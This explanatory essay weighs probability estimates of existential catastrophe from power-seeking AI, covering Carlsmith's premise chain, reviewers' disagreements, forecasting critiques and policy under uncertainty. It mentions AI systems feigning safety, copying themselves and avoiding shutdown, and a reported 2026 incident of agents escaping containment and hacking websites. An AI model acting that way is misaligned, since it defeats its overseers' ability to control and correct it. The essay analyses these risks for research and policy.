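The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

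| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
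| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise a probability of only 40% because developers might be able to train out most power-seeking, and ordinary testing should reveal many of the problems that remain. But an AI might pretend to be safe, or a company might use a risky system because its rivals were doing so. The fifth premise is also uncertain. A trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and governments might respond to such a disaster in time to prevent anything worse.

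Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the result a lot. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing this does not give new values for the premises.

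Carlsmith also had two general doubts. Detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong, often in ways nobody discussed beforehand, and most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve reviewers gave overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. A group of superforecasters later went through the same premises. The table compares their medians from May 2023 with Carlsmith's numbers and those of two reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad:

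| Premise | Kokotajlo | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible to build | 77% | 65% | 80% | 75% |
| Strong incentives | 90% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe versions much harder | 75% | 40% | 58% | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| Humanity loses power | 95% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 98% | 95% | 40% | 98% |
| Overall answer | 65% | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% |

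All four roughly agree about whether anyone will be able to build such systems by 2070. The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, but they were much more confident that people would limit the damage. Their 40% for the last premise is partly a moral judgement about whether a future run by AI would be bad, and Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to forecasters on that question.

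### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that splitting a prediction into many stages makes it look too unlikely, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, but Trump went on to win it.

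Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of the fallacy. People don't change their view of the later stages enough when they imagine that the early ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look improbable.

Nate Soares of MIRI applied this to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which produces about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but this was a weak check because he had deliberately kept his answers consistent. Soares's own quick estimates were 77% with three premises and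 69% with six.

An example with a hidden common cause shows how the first mistake works. Suppose that alignment (giving AI the goals its developers intend) is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, each step looks 50% likely, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. The true probability of all three steps is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5%. Once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If the second also happens, the chance of the third rises to 89%.

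Some evidence suggests that people make this mistake. The superforecasters' median probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but their overall answer was 1%. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall answer was 65%. Both gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky predicted. However, the overall answers may include catastrophes that don't fit the premises, and the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products.

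Yudkowsky had also criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people who have their bodies frozen will be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that businesses successfully use the same method to predict how many people will complete each step towards a purchase. But businesses can usually check their predictions for each step against what real customers do, and nobody can check estimates of an AI takeover that way.

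Carlsmith replied to Soares that some predictions do require many things to happen. For example, the claim that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you is very improbable, however few steps it is divided into. The difficulty is finding the real divisions in an argument. Carlsmith thinks a factor that affects several premises should become a premise itself.

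Soares also pointed out that survival can be split into steps. Suppose it requires that humanity has at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), that the technical problem is fairly easy (75%), and that researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently (60%). The chance of survival is then 22.5%. These were not Soares's own estimates. Someone who finds both these numbers and Carlsmith's reasonable has contradictory beliefs and needs to change some of them, so it is worth trying both chains before trusting either. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* similarly argued that a 5% chance of disaster means being 95% confident that there won't be one, which seemed to the commenter "an awful lot of confidence".

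### Steps that may be missing

Carlsmith's argument could also have too few premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) splits his third premise into two claims, that some AI systems will develop the wrong goals and that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them. It also adds the precondition that some systems will know they are AI and be able to tell whether they are still in training.

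If someone gave the third premise 40% while thinking only about wrong goals, and then decided that 60% of systems with wrong goals would seek power, the overall estimate would fall from 5% to 3%. But if the 40% already allowed for that doubt, adding another step would count it twice. Thorstad wanted a better argument for this link between having goals and seeking power.

Another reviewer, Levinstein, thought the argument paid too little attention to well-behaved AI systems, which might help people resist the others. This might lower the probability of the fifth premise, but Levinstein also noted that people might hand power to AI voluntarily, which would not depend on the earlier premises. Carlsmith accepts that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for this.

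### Whether the average is misleading

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates objects to using a single number for each premise. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming that someone builds AGI. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. Just over half gave a risk below 3%, because a single very low answer makes the whole product low. About 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%.

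Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world. Even if that is right, 1.6% is the wrong number to use for a bet. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 90%. The geometric mean is also 1.6%, and we are probably in the low-risk world. But across many such cases, catastrophe would happen 9.9% of the time, which is the ordinary average, so an insurer who charged for a risk of 1.6% would lose money.

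The simulations also treat disagreement between people as uncertainty about the world, and combine one person's optimism about one step with another's pessimism about the next. Bates admits that the method works badly when the answers are correlated. When respondents estimated the whole risk directly, their average was 23.2%. The simulations better support another of Bates's conclusions, that finding out whether the risk is high or low would be more useful than refining the average.

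### Predicting the end but not the path

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue that people can sometimes predict how something will end without knowing when or how it will get there. For example, nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt, and someone who plays against the best chess program can't predict its moves but can expect to lose. Yudkowsky and Soares think that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

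This avoids multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps, but it requires a reason why nearly every path ends in the same place. The reason comes from physics in the ice example and from many past games in the chess example. For AI, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that training will give a superintelligence goals that conflict with human survival, and that nobody will be able to stop it. These claims are close to Carlsmith's third and fifth premises, so the two approaches depend on much the same evidence.

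Carlsmith's reviewers disputed both claims. Garfinkel thought developers might easily select systems that don't seek power, and gave the third premise a 15% probability. Wallace suspected that nobody could build such systems without learning a good deal about how their goals work. Aschenbrenner gave the fifth premise a 20% probability, because competing AI systems, better computer security and control over computing power could help people regain control. He added that a system nobody managed to correct might have only slightly wrong values.

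Soares doubts that people will get much chance to correct problems. He thinks few AI systems would be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so developers might pass quickly through the range of capability between the two. He also expects governments to waste any warning they get. He predicted, for example, that Covid would not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though it cost trillions of dollars. Carlsmith found this fairly convincing but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that did affect the use of nuclear power.

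### Evolution, chimpanzees and golden retrievers

One of the main arguments that AI will develop the wrong goals is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. Soares argues that training an AI to produce certain results may likewise create a system that pursues something else.

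Carlsmith doesn't consider this strong evidence about what will happen when people are trying to prevent it. AI developers can watch for unwanted goals and design training to remove them, but no one guided natural selection this way. He has a similar reservation about the argument that AI could control our fate as we control that of chimpanzees, because chimpanzees never deliberately guided human evolution. Greater intelligence also doesn't always bring control. Chimpanzees, for example, are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

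Another objection, from the AI researcher Quintin Pope, is that people learn throughout their lives, so our ancestors and modern people are more like two systems trained separately than like one system moved to a new environment. The usual version of the analogy treats them as one system, which evolution trained in one environment and which then behaved differently in the modern one.

Matthew Barnett objects to most AI analogies, including this one. He thinks people choose them for the picture they create. Ajeya Cotra, for example, has compared training AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee and evolution analogies show things could go wrong, but not that they probably will. He would rather people argued from the details of how AI works. One reader replied that Barnett's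 own forecast, which he calls a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, also relies on intuition, and that its reasoning is harder to see.

The evolution analogy meets Bartha's first condition, because it shows that selecting for results can produce goals other than those results, and this could also hold for AI. It may fail the second, since deliberate testing and retraining could be a critical difference between AI training and evolution. Dog breeding is a closer match in that respect, and it did produce friendly animals, but dogs never became able to outwit their breeders. The evolution analogy is therefore a good reason to take the problem seriously, but it helps little in choosing between Garfinkel's 15% and Kokotajlo's 75%.

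### The Olympiad forecasts

People who make structural arguments rarely give probabilities for near-term events. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano did so after a long debate in 2021 about how suddenly AI would advance. Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem in a year's contest by then. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold.

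AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced for Google DeepMind in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, notes that the Google and OpenAI systems both scored 35 out of 42. Each solved the first five problems but failed the sixth, usually the hardest. Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem therefore held up better that year.

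Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, with a Brier score of 0.71 against 0.85, but neither was good. Christiano had agreed beforehand that Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit if AI succeeded, because Yudkowsky had given that outcome twice the probability. Someone who had trusted them equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained only a factor of 1.1. Christiano later added that it would be reasonable to change one's trust in either of them much less, since neither had thought carefully about the question.

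Christiano had also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought the result would reveal little about whether progress is generally smooth, because few people had worked on automated proofs and there was almost no trend to extend.

### What the risk arguments predicted

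According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, sceptics of AI takeover stories used to say they would expect warning signs first, such as AI agents escaping containment and working together to hack websites, or AI solving major mathematical problems. Both signs appeared in 2026, with the OpenAI agents' attack in July and the Millennium Prize solution in September.

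Aaronson concludes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation. The signs support the claim that agents pursuing a goal may take harmful steps nobody wanted. But they also support the sceptics, who had said that a takeover would not come without warning. Other predictions have done better or worse:

| Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Self-improving AI surpasses humanity in about 2020 (Yudkowsky, 1999) | Wrong |
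| A scaled-up GPT levels off at around GPT-4 (Yudkowsky, 2021) | Looks wrong |
| There are strong incentives to build AI that plans and acts (Carlsmith, 2021) | Right, since companies compete to sell AI agents |
| Smaller failures come before any trillion-dollar one (Carlsmith, 2021) | Right so far |
| AI may pass very quickly from harmless to able to kill everyone (Soares) | Not seen so far |
| AI becomes part of everyday life, with people constantly using it (Barnett, 2024) | Largely right |
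| People permanently lose control | Untested |

This record is mixed, and a different selection of predictions could make either side look better. Several of the successful predictions also fit more than one view. Barnett, who rejects most of the analogies for AI risk, was right about how widely people would use AI, but someone very worried about takeover could have predicted the same thing.

Among the reviewers, Kokotajlo gave the prediction about incentives a 90% probability and Thorstad gave it 20%, so its success is a reason to increase trust in Kokotajlo's view relative to Thorstad's by a factor of up to 4.5. But their overall estimates differ by a factor of about three million, including a factor of 750 from the third premise and 190 from the fifth.

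If the first two premises are now certain and the others stay the same, Carlsmith's original estimate rises from 5% to 9.9%. Evidence about the third premise would be the most useful for deciding whether the estimate should be much higher or lower. Garfinkel's low figure would be more plausible if developers trained harmful power-seeking out of their systems and it did not return as the systems became more capable. If it kept returning in forms that the developers' tests missed, Kokotajlo's higher figure would be more plausible.

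## Weighing arguments against probability estimates

Carlsmith's reviewers gave very different probabilities of catastrophe, and nothing has happened since that shows who was closest. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any such number. They don't object to researchers making these forecasts or companies using them. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, and that nobody can explain why one of these probabilities is better than another.

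### The case against using the numbers

A forecaster could try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases. Car insurers estimate risk this way. Their estimate for a driver might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers they compare, but that is accurate enough to set a price. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

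A tested theory could also support a probability estimate. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen, because they understand the physical relationship between size and frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

Extrapolation can fail even with plenty of data. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* extends a trend based on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and gets a 3 in a billion chance that an attack kills everyone in the next 50 years. But the trend would have to hold for attacks millions of times deadlier than any in the data. If the curve bent down slightly, the probability could be a thousand times smaller.

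Forecasters' track records can't settle disagreements like the one in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor show why with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it takes about a trillion forecasts before the better forecaster is 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

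The figure of a trillion forecasts depends heavily on the setup. If both forecasters predict the same events, luck affects their scores almost equally, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. If all the events have a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Exaggerated fears of rare events are therefore much easier to detect than they would be if a trillion forecasts were needed. But nobody has 1,000 resolved forecasts about anything much like an AI takeover, so the argument still holds for extinction.

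### The case for using them anyway

Forecasters who defend these estimates reply that the alternative is vaguer language. One reader may take "negligible" to mean 1%, and another one in a million. Probabilities also let people say how much an event such as a major AI cyberattack would change their minds.

They add that forecasts can be useful without an obvious reference class. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, newspapers disagreed about whether it would, while the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% two weeks before the invasion. This only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because countries have invaded their neighbours many times and the forecasters could follow the news about Russian troops.

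*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI to those of the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger. Those engineers also had no large trials to draw on. Rough, disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, and people who have to make a decision have no alternative to them when doing nothing is one of the options.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that doubts about the reliability of forecasts also apply to the essay's own claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation. They also recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

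Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't reduce the risk. Their argument is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between a 1% and a 3% probability, but a poor reason to treat the probability as zero.

A single number can also hide how much the forecaster knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. If the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But the hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the higher one Plausibility, and the gap between them represents ignorance.

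An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may have solid evidence on both sides, in which case Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. Or the expert may have almost no evidence, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. This would make their answers easier to interpret, but a government would still need to decide how to act on a range as wide as 0.1% to 99.7%.

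### Allowing for a flawed argument

Suppose a safety report says that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

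Serious arguments sometimes contain flaws. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the risk of destroying the Earth through an exotic form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

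Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence, but nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still extremely low.

The same formula works for AI. Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, you think it is 90% likely to be sound, and you would put the risk at 10% if it isn't. The total is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the case where the argument is flawed, so the result depends mostly on the 10%:

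| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.19% |
| 10% | 1.09% |
| 50% | 5.09% |

The main weakness of the method is that the risk if the argument is flawed is usually the hardest part to estimate. People may choose a high number because it sounds modest. titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure it won't erupt, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower.

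Additional arguments can reduce the problem. If a second, independent argument also gives 0.1% and is 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both are flawed is 1%, and the total probability falls to about 0.2%. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of CERN's Large Hadron Collider for combining several arguments, so that each still gives some assurance if the others fail.

The correction matters most for extreme estimates. With the same assumptions, a 5% risk estimate, like Carlsmith's original one, rises only to 5.5%, while a 99% estimate falls to about 90%. People who are nearly certain of doom should therefore allow for mistakes too.

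### Long chains and many weak arguments

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, describes two ways to weigh multiple arguments. In sequence thinking, a person combines all the considerations in one model and accepts its conclusion, as when Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises. Someone using cluster thinking looks at the question from several perspectives and limits the weight given to any uncertain one.

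Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each dollar saves, then cuts the space charity's estimate by 95% because it is speculative and by 75%, 80% and 95% for other doubts. These cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but space colonisation might involve so many future lives that it still exceeds the vaccine charity's. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in the space charity's favour, but gives more weight to the vaccine charity's better evidence and the track record of similar charities.

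The cap protects against a missing step or a badly wrong number. For example, Robin Hanson's case for having your body frozen after death has ten steps, each of which he thinks is 50 to 80% likely. If the true probability of one step is 1 in 100,000, the final estimate is far too high. Karnofsky also gives the example of someone who knows they are drunk and has thought of a clever argument for jumping from a height. They shouldn't jump, however large the expected benefit.

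Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking because it makes assumptions explicit, so other people can criticise them, and because it can lead to important ideas that conventional wisdom would reject. He admits he was slow to accept some ideas about global catastrophic risks because they first looked to him like naive chains of logic. He recommends sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for the final decision.

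Cluster thinking is sensible for choosing a charity but harder to apply to AI. It requires stronger evidence for stranger conclusions, so people who use it will tend to underestimate a danger that really is unprecedented. It also has no rule for how tightly to cap the weight given to a single argument. Someone who says "I see no problem with your argument, but I'm not giving it much weight" may be wise or may just be avoiding an unwelcome conclusion, and other people will find it difficult to tell which.

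The arguments may also be less independent than they look. If you start with a 1% chance of catastrophe, five independent arguments that each double the odds multiply them by 32 and raise the probability to 24%. If all five depend on the same assumption, together they may justify only one doubling, which gives 2%. Surveys, expert forecasts and structural arguments about AI risk overlap in this way because many of the people behind them have read the same books and talked to one another.

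### Looking for questions that would change minds

Another approach is to find out what would make people agree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an eight-week project from 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were worried about AI, and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100.

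The definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. It would not include a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of AI.

The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes did not all come from the discussion, as three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

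One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

But an average can hide large changes. The institute's example of a fairly informative question is one that would move someone from 25% to 6.2% after one answer and to 29.7% after the other. The first answer has only a 20% chance, so this person will probably end up slightly more worried.

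The worried participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Questions about AI's economic effects in the next few years were not strong cruxes for either group.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years.

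These results come from a small, hand-picked group, and other people might find better questions. But the method can't help much if people disagree mainly about what will happen centuries from now. Someone who is right about 2030 may still be wrong about 2100, since short-run accuracy was only weakly related to estimates of risk in the earlier tournament. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more than theory would, so it would be worth asking the same people again after the OpenAI agents' attack in July 2026.

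Some of the sceptics already considered their own estimates alarmingly high. One wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of most people dying as to a 25% chance. If that is right, the two sides could agree on policy even if they still disagreed about the probability.

### Policies for more than one future

Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for AGI in a similar way. They would start with measures that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems properly and tracking what those systems can do.

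Other policies depend on when AGI will arrive. Imposing strict safety rules now makes sense only if AGI is near, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if there is time to react. The review recommends stating these assumptions openly and deciding in advance what evidence would be a reason to reconsider them. For example, planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research.

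The right evidence depends on the policy. An AI that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so security measures should depend on what AI can do in tests, even if few people use it. Support for people who lose their jobs can depend on actual job losses, but governments should start setting up retraining and insurance schemes early because these take years.

Sarma and colleagues accept that preparing too much has drawbacks too. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They also warn against policies that change automatically when AI passes a threshold, because it is hard to know beforehand which thresholds will matter.

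The approach has two important weaknesses. The review admits that many of the preparations will not be ready if AGI arrives within a few years. Someone also still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to plan for. A policy that works for risks between 0.1% and 10% may be useless at 50%, so excluding a 50% risk from the planning is itself a judgement about probability.

### An example where the methods disagree

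Suppose a government has the argument from earlier, which puts the risk at 0.1% and is 90% likely to be sound, with a 10% risk if it is flawed. A catastrophe would cost 10,000 units. The government can do nothing, spend 1 unit on testing AI systems, which removes a fifth of the risk, or spend 30 units on halting the development of more powerful AI, which removes half of it. The table adds the cost of each policy to the expected loss from the remaining risk:

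| Policy | Argument sound (0.1% risk) | Argument flawed (10% risk) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 1,000 | 109 |
| Test | 9 | 801 | 88.2 |
| Halt | 35 | 530 | 84.5 |

Under Ord and colleagues' formula, a halt has the lowest weighted average. But a government that wants a policy to be better than doing nothing, whether or not the argument is sound, would choose testing, because a halt costs more than it saves if the argument is sound.

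The case for a halt depends on whether the risk with a flawed argument is 10% or 8%. At 8%, testing has the lower average risk, and nobody can estimate the risk with a flawed argument precisely enough to distinguish 8% from 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject the assumption that a halt cuts the risk in half, since they expect restrictions to increase it. Even with an accurate probability of catastrophe, a government would not know how much any policy would change it.

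Testing also has a serious drawback. If the argument is flawed, testing leads to a loss 271 units greater than a halt would, whereas a halt adds only 26 units of loss compared with testing if the argument is sound. A government that wanted to limit its greatest possible regret would therefore choose the halt, even without estimating how likely each case is. The choice of policy here depends on how "works in every scenario" is defined.

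The government could also test first and decide about a halt later. Suppose the tests find dangerous behaviour that is five times as likely if the reassuring argument is flawed as if it is sound. The chance that the argument is flawed rises from 10% to 36%, and the overall risk rises from 1.1% to 3.6%. The average loss would then be 212 units with a halt and 292 with continued testing. A halt would remain the better choice even if the risk with a flawed argument were only 5%. This plan depends on the tests revealing the danger early enough for a halt to work.
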